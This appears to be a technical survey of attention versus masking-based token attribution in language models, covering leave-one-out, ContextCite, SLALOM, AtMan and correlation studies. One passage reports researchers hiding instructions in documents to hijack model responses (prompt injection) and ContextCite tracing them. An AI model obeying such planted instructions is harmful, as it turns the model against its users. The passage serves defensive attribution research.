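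| LIME, Kernel SHAP | The user decides; often hundreds or thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | About $3\times10^{29}$ |

The runs can happen in parallel, and every statement in a response can use the same set of masked contexts. Even so, an explanation with 32 runs takes about 32 times as much compute as the response itself, which is too much for many products.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests several shortcuts, including running the maskings on a smaller model in place of the original, and reports that smaller substitutes produce scores that match the original model's less closely. It describes ContextCite as another way to approximate leave-one-out. That description is reasonable when each source has a separate effect, but in the film review the two methods estimate different numbers, 0.01 and 0.225.

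In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own tests, ContextCite with 32 maskings matched or beat leave-one-out throughout. The tests covered two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One measure was the fall in log-probability after removing the top one, three or five sentences. No method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, so any advantage for ContextCite on this measure must come from removing three or five, where redundancy matters.

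### Checking a surrogate against real maskings

A surrogate makes predictions about maskings it has never encountered, and a researcher can test them. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which comes from research on how training examples influence a model. The researcher draws $m$ new random maskings $v^{(1)},\dots,v^{(m)}$, runs the model on each, and compares the real probabilities with the sums of the scores of whatever each masking leaves in:

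$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\{f(v^{(j)})\},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i v_i^{(j)}\bigr\}\Bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the sums put all the maskings in the right order. Any method that gives each token a number can take this test, including leave-one-out and attention.

Because the LDS compares only rankings, it can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong. In the film review, leave-one-out scores of 0.01 and Shapley values of 0.225 both get a perfect LDS, because both imply that the probability is higher with two negative words than with one, and higher with one than with none.

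Suppose the review also contains the word "slow", which adds 0.05 regardless of which other words are present. Leave-one-out now ranks "slow" first, well above the two words that affect the prediction most. Leave-one-out's LDS over all eight maskings is still 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the Shapley values. A method can therefore have a fairly high LDS and still get the top of the ranking wrong.

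In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica, and two sentences of the context accounted for most of the answer. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone, so the linear surrogate fitted well. The researchers suspect the fit would fail if many sentences contained the same information, and they suggest users leave a few maskings out of the fit and use them to check the LDS before trusting the scores.

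On a reading-comprehension dataset, ContextCite had a lower LDS when scoring words than when scoring sentences, though it still matched or beat the other methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many individual words, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. The good results for sentences are therefore at best a rough upper limit on how well masking ranks tokens.

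### Are transformers additive?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, object to all linear surrogates. An additive model gives each token a fixed weight and adds the weights up. They prove that a transformer can't behave like this, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses a text that repeats a single word, such as "perfect". All copies have the same value vector in the first layer. Because the attention weights sum to 1, averaging these vectors gives the same result whether the text contains one "perfect" or ten. The same argument applies to each later layer. An additive model would add the word's weight ten times for ten copies.

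The proof leaves out position information, which real transformers have and could in principle use to count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't undo the averaging for every possible text, and they tested this on unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models. They generated short texts from a ten-word vocabulary, gave each word a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and drew each text's label from the sum of its words' weights. After training, the transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared. Simple fully connected networks learned the additive rule reasonably well.

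Their alternative surrogate, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers. The value $v$ is the log-odds the token would produce alone, and the importance $s$ determines its share when other tokens are present:

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j\exp(s(t_j))}$$

This is the form of a single attention head, and it handles redundancy well. If the neutral words in the film review have a value of zero, SLALOM reproduces all four probabilities exactly when each negative word has a value of about 3.17 and an exponentiated importance about 6.6 times that of all the neutral words combined. One negative word already gets most of the weight in the average, so a second changes the result little.

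When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor. But it has nearly no advantage when the aim is only to rank tokens. In a test that deleted tokens from film reviews, where lower scores are better, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 over the three models. LIME averaged 0.094, almost entirely because it did badly on GPT-2.

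Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) defend linear surrogates by arguing that they often reach a high LDS in practice. This is consistent with the proof, which is about one additive rule for all possible texts, because ContextCite fits new weights for each text and has to cover only the maskings of that text. The two groups also measure success differently. SLALOM's test penalises errors in the size of a prediction, while the LDS penalises only errors in the order of predictions.

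They more or less agree that linear surrogates break down on redundant text, and a text that repeats "perfect" is an extreme case. A linear surrogate therefore seems a sensible default for ranking sentences with separate content, but a poor one for predicting the effect of removing words that repeat each other.

### Blocking attention inside the model

The methods described so far change the text. A researcher with access to the network's internals can instead leave the text unchanged and block the routes by which a token affects the output.

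*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses attention knockout to study how models recall facts. Researchers set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, as left-to-right models do to hide later positions. They do this for all heads in a chosen group of layers and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

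Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, both small and old by current standards, on unfinished facts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in blocks of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

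Deleting "Beats Music" from the prompt could not have revealed this order, because deletion removes the words from every layer at once. But knockout doesn't measure everything a word contributes, because it blocks only the direct route to the last position, and some of the word's information may have reached other positions in earlier layers. Knockout can also block information that was added to the word's position later. Geva and colleagues found that by the upper layers, the network's feed-forward parts have added many facts about a subject to the last position of its name.

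Later studies use "knockout" for other interventions too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocks the output of whole attention or feed-forward parts. In Qwen models, it finds that early attention layers contribute more at the last subject token than the feed-forward parts do. Blocking these parts helps locate where a model retrieves a fact, but doesn't rank the tokens of a prompt.

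*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) ranks tokens by how much less probable the target text becomes when each token is suppressed. To suppress a token, it multiplies every attention score that the token receives by 0.1, in all heads and layers. In the paper's example, GPT-J continues "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries", and suppressing "burgers" has by far the largest effect. The method needs one run per token, as leave-one-out does, but very little extra memory. The gradient-based method it was compared with more than doubled the memory of an ordinary run.

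Multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 doesn't always suppress the token. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, changing the first score to 0.2 lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.25. But if the scores are −2, 1 and 0, changing the first to −0.2 raises its weight from 0.04 to 0.18. An AtMan score can therefore mix the effects of decreasing and increasing attention to a token.

AtMan also accounts for redundancy. When it suppresses a token, it suppresses, less strongly, any others whose initial vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that token's. Deiseroth and colleagues needed this mainly for images, where one object covers many patches. In the film review, AtMan might suppress "dull" and "lifeless" together and give each nearly the full 0.45. Both words would then rank high, although their scores would add up to about twice their joint effect.

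Deiseroth and colleagues used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, to check how well the tokens each method highlighted matched the labelled answer. AtMan had an average precision of 73.7, compared with 72.7 for an earlier method that combines attention with gradients, and 49.5 and 51.7 for two plain gradient methods. This again tests plausibility more than faithfulness. By the same measure, they found that complete masking worked less well than the partial suppression they chose.

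### Confident answers to broken inputs

Input masking always alters the text the model receives, so the model's output may change because of the damage to the text as well as the missing information. The damage can raise or lower a token's importance score.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that models can be far too confident about inputs that no longer make sense. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question or sentence as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one example from SQuAD, they reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

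On average, they could reduce SQuAD questions to 2.27 words this way. People scored 31.7 out of 100 on the reduced questions, compared with 80.6 on the full ones. The models were specialised readers from before BERT, so these figures are weak evidence about current language models. The problem for masking scores is more general, because a score near zero may mean either that a word carried nothing useful or that the model stays confident whichever words are removed.

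Scores also changed abruptly as Feng and colleagues removed words. In one question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed only the lowest-ranked word. They regard such cases as failures of the model and not of leave-one-out, which measures the model's behaviour accurately. That seems right for leave-one-out scores on the full text, but it doesn't help someone who reads the scores as a list of the evidence the model used.

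Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, worried about the reverse effect, in which an odd input makes the model less confident and an unimportant token looks important. Replacing the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding symbol lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, though few readers would say the comma carried that much of the sentiment.

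### Substituting likely words

Kim and colleagues replace the token with words that could plausibly stand in its place. BERT, which learned to fill gaps in text, supplies the candidates and their probabilities, and the method averages the classifier's output over them:

$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{\tilde x_i} p(y\mid \tilde x_i,x_{-i})\;p(\tilde x_i\mid x_{-i})$$

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so researchers skip candidate replacements with a probability below 0.00001. Scoring each token still takes many model runs instead of one.

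On film reviews, words that people had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding. The method also did better in a test that replaced the top-ranked tokens and measured the area under the falling probability curve, where lower is better. Its area was 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for an "unknown word" symbol. That test also used substitutes from BERT, which probably favours a ranking built in the same way.

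Substitution also changes what the score measures. A word that BERT can guess from its surroundings gets a low score, even if the classifier relies on it heavily, because most of the substitutes will resemble it. This worsens the problem of scoring redundant words. If a review calls a film "dull and lifeless", BERT may well replace "lifeless" with another negative word, and the prediction will hardly change.

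### Five replacement rules compared

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five rules for replacing masked tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, ten of each with different random seeds, on film reviews (SST-2) and on pairs of sentences that may agree or contradict each other (SNLI). They then masked a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens under each rule and measured accuracy. Since every rule removed the same tokens, they attributed any difference in accuracy to the rule, and treated a larger drop as a sign that the masked texts were further from the model's training data.

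| Rule | What replaces the token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The token stays, but no position can attend to it | Among the two best |
| Mask symbol | BERT's or RoBERTa's special gap symbol | Among the two best |
| Deletion | Nothing; the text closes up | Up to 4.72 points behind the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros | Up to 10.45 points behind the mask symbol (BERT, SST-2) |
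| Substitution | Likely words from a language model, averaged | Often more than 10 points behind the best rule |

The better of the two leading rules beat the third-best by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa on SNLI, and by up to 2.42 for BERT and 4.72 for RoBERTa on SST-2. Hase and colleagues recommend either of these two rules for models trained in the ordinary way.

These results conflict with Kim and colleagues on two points. Kim's group left out the mask symbol because it doesn't appear in a classifier's task training, so they expected it to be an obvious out-of-distribution input. But replacing tokens with the mask symbol was one of the two best rules, perhaps because the symbol appeared so often in BERT's and RoBERTa's earlier training.

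Substitution, the rule Kim's group proposed, did worst, perhaps partly because Hase's group replaced up to 80% of a text. Kim's group had replaced only single tokens, or at most 20% of a text in their test. A language model that has to fill in most of a sentence will write a different sentence, which may deserve a different label. The loss of accuracy would then come from the new words and wouldn't show that the text looks strange to the classifier. Accuracy is therefore a better test of how much information a rule removes than of how natural the resulting text is.

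### Random seeds and training on masked text

Hase and colleagues argue that if a researcher replaces a token and a single trained model's output changes, the replacement caused the change. For such a model, they are unconvinced by the common complaint that, with out-of-distribution inputs, nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text looked strange.

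Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model has learned nothing about inputs unlike any in its training. Its output on those inputs depends heavily on accidents such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. A word's score is the output for the word minus the output for a mask symbol, about which the training data contained no information. Suppose a model trained with one random seed happens to give the mask symbol a 0.50 chance of being positive, and a model trained with another seed gives it 0.90. If both models give "good" 0.95, the word's score is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although they learned the same thing about it. The example is deliberately extreme. A model that reads whole sentences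 can at least use the remaining words.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every example to the training data, keeping the original label and a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, for BERT on SNLI, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappeared.

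Feng and colleagues had tried nearly the opposite remedy, training their models to be as uncertain as possible about reduced inputs. The shortest SQuAD questions that preserved the model's prediction then grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy. A model trained this way should have low confidence in any prediction from a fragment, while a model trained the other way should predict the most likely answer from the words that remain. Masking scores will differ between the two, and it isn't obvious which behaviour is correct, because that depends on what a missing word is supposed to mean.

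Both remedies also change the model, so they suit someone who is building a classifier and wants to explain it later, but not someone who needs to explain a model already in use.

Training on masked texts also made explanations score worse on the usual measures. Comprehensiveness for the best token sets found by random search fell by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were too favorable, because it is easier to find removals that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never learned to handle missing tokens.

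The same experiments show that tokens that score well individually don't necessarily make a good group. With a limit of about 1,000 runs per explanation, LIME did worse on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons than a method that tried random sets of tokens and kept the best set. This search has an advantage because it optimises sufficiency directly, but it can also find tokens that work only in combination.

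### Masking in current language models

People who study a large language model usually can't retrain it on masked text, so they rely on choosing removals that do little damage. ContextCite deletes whole sentences and joins up the rest, which leaves grammatical text. In their 2025 paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues extend this to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They remove parts of the reasoning, such as sentences, and measure how probable the original answer remains. (They use such maskings to train a cheaper method based on attention.)

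Whole sentences still depend on each other. If a context mentions John, then Charlie, and then something that "he" does, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The response causes a similar problem, because the model reads its own earlier words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response in which the model first gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. Masking the birth date in the context may hardly affect the second statement, because the first still contains the year. The scores for the second statement would then wrongly suggest that the context did not contribute to it.

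A low score can also mean that the model learned a fact in training and can produce it without the sentence that supports it. The score correctly reflects that sentence's low influence, but it will surprise readers who expect the ranking to work as a list of citations. The rule for replacing masked tokens also remains a source of doubt, because in tests from 2026 changing the rule could change the assessment of a ranking.

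Masking works well when a single passage drastically changes the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack a model's response, an attack known as prompt injection. Their masking method, ContextCite, ranked the hidden text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 automatically generated ones, though these samples are small.

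In one informative miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an encyclopedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model still refused after the researchers removed the attack.

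## How often do the two rankings agree?

Correlations between attention and masking rankings range from almost zero to about 0.7. The high values come from small models that mix little information between words, or from summaries of attention designed to undo that mixing. There is less evidence for large language models, and some of it comes from comparing attention with gradients instead of masking scores.

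### Recurrent networks in 2019

Jain and Wallace tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and give each word a vector that can depend on the whole text. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, with no layers or heads to choose between. Jain and Wallace calculated Kendall's tau between these weights and the absolute values of the words' leave-one-out scores.

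They also compared attention with gradients. A word's gradient measures how quickly the output changes when the word's input vector shifts slightly, so it resembles a masking score for a very small change. The table gives the mean tau for each dataset, or a range of means where they reported classes separately. "Significant" is the share of texts in which the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was statistically significant.

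| Dataset | Average words | Attention and leave-one-out | Significant | Attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.33–0.34 | 47% | 0.38–0.40 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.30–0.31 | 98–99% | 0.37 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 20 | 0.29–0.40 | 44–69% | 0.45 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.05–0.14 | 28–51% | 0.08–0.13 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 36 | 0.32–0.35 | 73–80% | 0.35–0.42 |
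| Diabetes in hospital records | 1,858 | 0.38–0.44 | 100% | 0.38–0.47 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 2,188 | 0.42–0.44 | 100% | 0.42–0.43 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.16 | 95% | 0.20 |
| Artificial stories (bAbI, three tasks) | 8, 67, 421 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 | 45%, 40%, 94% | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 14 | 0.43–0.44 | 59–61% | 0.36–0.42 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.05 means the two rankings put 52.5% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A tau of 0.44 means 72%. The plain average over all classes and tasks is about 0.32, or 66% of pairs.

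The column of significant results is a poor measure of how strongly the two rankings agree, because significance depends mostly on text length. To be significant at the 5% level, tau must reach about 0.33 for a text of 19 words but only 0.10 for one of 179 words. This is why nearly every IMDB review has a significant result while fewer than half of the SST sentences do, even though the SST sentences have a slightly higher mean tau.

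Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either. On average, their tau was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out scores, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. SNLI was the only exception to the first comparison.

The results changed a lot when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Tau between attention and leave-one-out rose by about 0.375 on average, which would put it near 0.7. Some algebra helps to explain the rise. Let $h_t$ be the vector for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight and $\bar h$ the weighted average that goes to the output layer. Deleting word $t$ and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 changes the average by

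$$\bar h_{\setminus t}-\bar h=\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(\bar h-h_t)$$

The first factor grows with the attention weight, so a heavily attended word has a large masking score unless its vector is close to the average or differs from it only in ways that don't affect the output. The formula fails in a BiLSTM because deleting a word also changes the vectors of the other words. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention heatmaps for such models are problematic because they display each weight over a single word, even though the weight applies to a vector that may hold information from the whole text.

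### Removing weights instead of words

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test. They kept the text and the encoder unchanged, set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and reran only the output layer. The formula above then holds exactly, even for a recurrent encoder. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, with five or ten classes per dataset. Some classifiers attended to words and others to whole sentences.

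Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by as much as 0.4.

A single weight also rarely determined the prediction. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, 7.6% to 12.2% of test cases, depending on the dataset, changed predicted class when the highest weight was removed but not when a random one was. The reverse happened in roughly 1% to 3%. Neither removal changed the prediction in 84% to 90% of cases, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith think this is partly due to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

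They then removed weights from the top of a ranking down until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention often required fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients (here, how quickly the model's confidence changes with each attention weight) did better still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test cases. In all 16, the cases where the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

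This shows that ranking by attention doesn't find the smallest decisive set, but it doesn't show how much larger attention's set is than the smallest one. Finding the minimum would mean trying every subset, which is impossible for long texts. Serrano and Smith don't claim that gradients find it either.

The number of attention weights that had to be removed to change a model's prediction depended strongly on how far its encoder spreads information. Recurrent models that attended to words often kept their prediction until most of the weights were gone. Models whose encoder looked only at a few neighbouring words changed their prediction much sooner. Without any encoder, the share of weights that had to be removed fell sharply, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace's simple encoder showed the same pattern, although this test never removes a word.

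### A small transformer

None of these models was a transformer. A transformer mixes information across positions in every layer, so one would expect attention in its upper layers to match masking scores poorly. Abnar and Zuidema found this in their small singular-or-plural verb classifier. For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced each token in turn with an "unknown word" symbol and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between these masking scores and attention from the classification token.

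| Attention summary | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow agree with the masking ranking much more than raw attention does in the last layer, but only slightly more in the first, before information from different tokens has mixed. For this model, raw attention from the first layer alone gives nearly all the benefit of rollout.

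Agreement also varied widely between sentences. The standard deviation was 0.39 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.24 for rollout. The raw attention ranking therefore probably ran opposite to the masking ranking in a fair number of sentences.

The task is unusually easy for attention. The number of the verb depends on its subject, so one noun often determines the answer, and a small model may well locate that noun in its first layer. Agreement was much lower on sentiment in film reviews. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, Abnar and Zuidema reported correlations only with gradients, using 100 examples. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the small classifier. Changing the model and the task therefore made far more difference than changing how attention was summarised.

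*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* objects that the two researchers never tested rollout or flow against relevance labels independent of the network. Such labels, for example evidence marked by people, mostly test plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted words look right. Omitting this test leaves a real gap in the evidence on plausibility, but it matters less for agreement with masking.

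### Large language models

For language models that answer questions about a supplied text, how well the two rankings agree depends on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that, in the earlier ContextCite tests, attention-based methods were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and anyone who relies on averaged attention should check it against some masking scores from the same model.

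Differences between heads may be part of the explanation. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about the kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the model's answer. Two heads in other layers attend to parts of the report that seem unrelated to the question. Averaging over all heads mixes these three patterns.

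*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared explanation methods for text summarisation. On XSum, a dataset of news articles, attention had a pairwise rank agreement of 0.54 with LIME's masking-based scores and 0.75 with DeepLIFT, which traces differences in the output back through the network. Judging by its name, this measure is the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order. If so, chance would give 0.5, and the two scores would correspond to a Kendall's tau of only 0.08 for LIME and 0.5 for DeepLIFT. The Spearman correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT fits that reading.

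### Attention and influence across models

In October 2026, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello published a much larger comparison, *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They added up the attention each token receives over all heads and positions, after multiplying each weight by the size of what the head writes from that token. They compared these totals with each token's influence, meaning how strongly the model's outputs at all positions respond to tiny changes in the token's input vector. This is a gradient measure, calculated with every token present. They removed the average effect of position from both measures, so the correlations don't come from a shared preference for early or late tokens.

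In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the mean Spearman correlation between the two rankings over 85 documents was 0.64. With plain attention weights, it was 0.53. It fell to 0.02 when attention on one document was paired with influence on another.

The same paper also compares 16 models with one another. It compares each model's attention map with the average attention map from other models, and does the same for influence maps. The agreement scores are 0.86 for attention and 0.77 for influence, which means that different models attend to much the same tokens and respond to much the same tokens. These scores don't measure whether attention agrees with influence. Maiorca and colleagues measured that link within a single model only for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

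Another of their experiments is a reason for caution about even that link. They calculated influence for four Mamba models, which process text without any attention mechanism, and compared it with the average attention of the transformers. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which does use attention. Influence in models without attention therefore matched the transformers' attention almost as well as influence in a transformer did.

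A correlation of about 0.5 between attention and influence can arise because both tend to be higher for the same kinds of words. The researchers could partly predict the shared attention map from the text alone (correlation 0.52), using properties such as each word's grammatical role and predictability. An attention ranking could therefore correlate fairly well with influence and still reveal little about how a particular model processed a particular text. A better check would test whether a model's own attention predicts token influence in that model better than another model's attention does.

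These maps also add up effects on every later position in a document. Explaining one answer requires finding the tokens that affected that answer, and those effects may be a small and untypical part of the total. The 0.64 therefore doesn't show how well attention would identify those tokens.

### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

*Thought Anchors* compares several ways to find the steps that mattered in a model's written reasoning. It uses 20 solutions that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for ten maths problems, one correct and one incorrect for each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

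The attention measure uses the receiver heads described earlier, which concentrate on a few sentences. The researchers compared it with two interventions:

- **Resampling.** They let the model rewrite the solution 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They keep only the rewrites in which the new sentence means something different, and compare what follows. This resembles masking with a substitute, except that the model supplies the substitute and then continues from it, so the text stays natural.
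- **Attention suppression.** They block attention to the sentence from every later position, in all layers and heads, and measure how far the predictions for later tokens change.

Sentences that got more attention from receiver heads tended to have more effect on later sentences under resampling, but the mean Spearman correlation was only 0.22 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30). The two interventions, resampling and suppression, agreed with each other no better. Their correlation averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. The researchers expected something like this, because suppression should capture the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

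The 0.22 and the 0.20 are not strictly comparable, since one comes from ranking sentences and the other from ranking pairs of sentences. Still, another intervention matches resampling just as weakly as attention does, so attention is unlikely to be the only reason for the weak match. Random noise also lowers all these figures. Resampling scores are unstable when fewer than about ten of the rewrites differ in meaning from the original.

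The two rankings seem to agree more when sentences are grouped into broad types. Sentences that make a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack ("Wait..."), score high on both receiver-head attention and resampling, while routine calculations score low on both. Sentences that check earlier work are an exception, because they receive a lot of attention but have a fairly small effect on the answer.

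An older measure partly contradicts these results. When researchers stop the model after each sentence and force it to answer immediately, calculations appear to matter most. In one solution, the model was heading for the wrong answer, 20 bits, until sentence 13, where it began to convert the number to decimal. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forcing an immediate answer did not, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation that the sentence started.

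According to the paper, its comparison has two weaknesses. A sentence's position in the solution affects its receiver-head score, and suppression gives the model an out-of-distribution input.

### What a low correlation leaves open

Tau can be misleadingly low when two rankings disagree about the order of unimportant tokens. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, of which five are important. Two rankings put these five at the top in the same order, and each arranges the other 95 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs of tokens, 485 include an important one, and the rankings agree on all of those. They agree on about half of the rest, so the expected tau is 485/4,950, or 0.10. In a text of 20 tokens, the same agreement about five important tokens would give 0.45.

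A moderate correlation can also overstate how well the two rankings agree on the most important words. If both rankings put the same 50 function words below the same 50 content words, but order the words within each group at random, tau is about 0.51, although the two lists of top words have little in common.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise, and that attention and leave-one-out scores may agree about the few most important words. They reply that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was clearly higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores. The reply has some force but doesn't settle the matter, because gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a change in the input. They may therefore agree even about very small effects, whose order is unimportant.

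The hospital records, the longest texts in the study, had a tau of 0.38 to 0.44. In a record of 2,000 words, perfect agreement about 20 important words and none about the rest would give a tau of only 0.02, so the attention and masking rankings must agree about the order of many more words than that. But this could be mostly because both separate medical terms from filler, and tau can't show whether they pick out the same decisive terms. Top-k overlap would be more informative here.

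Some researchers object to judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) points out that people have used these correlations both to discredit attention and to defend it. It argues that a correlation can't measure the quality of an explanation unless we know the correct ranking. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that the other methods correlate poorly among themselves, especially for a transformer. In two of its examples, tau averaged 0.01 and 0.05 across all methods. If the established methods disagree this much, there seems to be little reason to require attention to agree with them.

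This is a good argument against treating LIME or gradients as the truth, but a weaker one against leave-one-out scores, which measure the actual effect of removing a token. If attention has a tau of 0.1 with leave-one-out scores over a whole text, it predicts the effects of single removals poorly, even if it is useful for something else.

But an attention ranking can identify the evidence well even when it predicts the effects of single removals poorly. In the earlier film review, leave-one-out gave "dull" and "lifeless" almost no importance. An attention ranking with both words at the top would score poorly against leave-one-out, although most readers would prefer it. Comparing attention with the effects of removing groups of tokens would be fairer in such cases.

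### Texts and tasks

The kind of text seems to matter, as well as the amount of mixing in the model. Jain and Wallace suggest that attention agrees better with the other measures when a few words reliably indicate the answer, as in tweets that report a drug reaction or records that mention diabetes. Their figures support this for the tweets, where tau with leave-one-out was 0.40 for the positive class and 0.29 for the negative one. The diabetes figures show the opposite, with 0.38 for the positive class and 0.44 for the negative one.

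The lowest agreement in their study was on a task the model did well. On hockey and baseball posts, the BiLSTM had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.94, but tau was only 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. A likely reason is that such posts are full of team names, player names and sporting terms, any of which identifies the sport. Removing one would change almost nothing, so the leave-one-out ranking would be largely noise. Agreement was also low, at 0.11, on the second bAbI task, which requires two separate facts from a story. The model answered only 48% of those questions correctly, so agreement may have been low because it hadn't learned the task.

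## Why can a heavily attended token have little effect?

One reason is that a head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. The table shows a head that attends to three tokens, with a single number in place of each value vector. The head's output is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.37.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of output | Output with its value set to zero | Output with the token deleted |
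|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 19% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 108% | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 | −27% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Token A gets 70% of the attention but makes the smallest contribution in magnitude. Token B's contribution is larger than the total output because token C's contribution is in the opposite direction and cancels part of it.

The last two columns show that a token's measured effect depends on whether a researcher sets its value to zero or deletes it. Setting A's value to zero lowers the output only from 0.37 to 0.30. Deleting A raises the output to 1.00, a bigger change than deleting B or C would cause, because A's attention weight then goes to B and C and makes their contributions larger.

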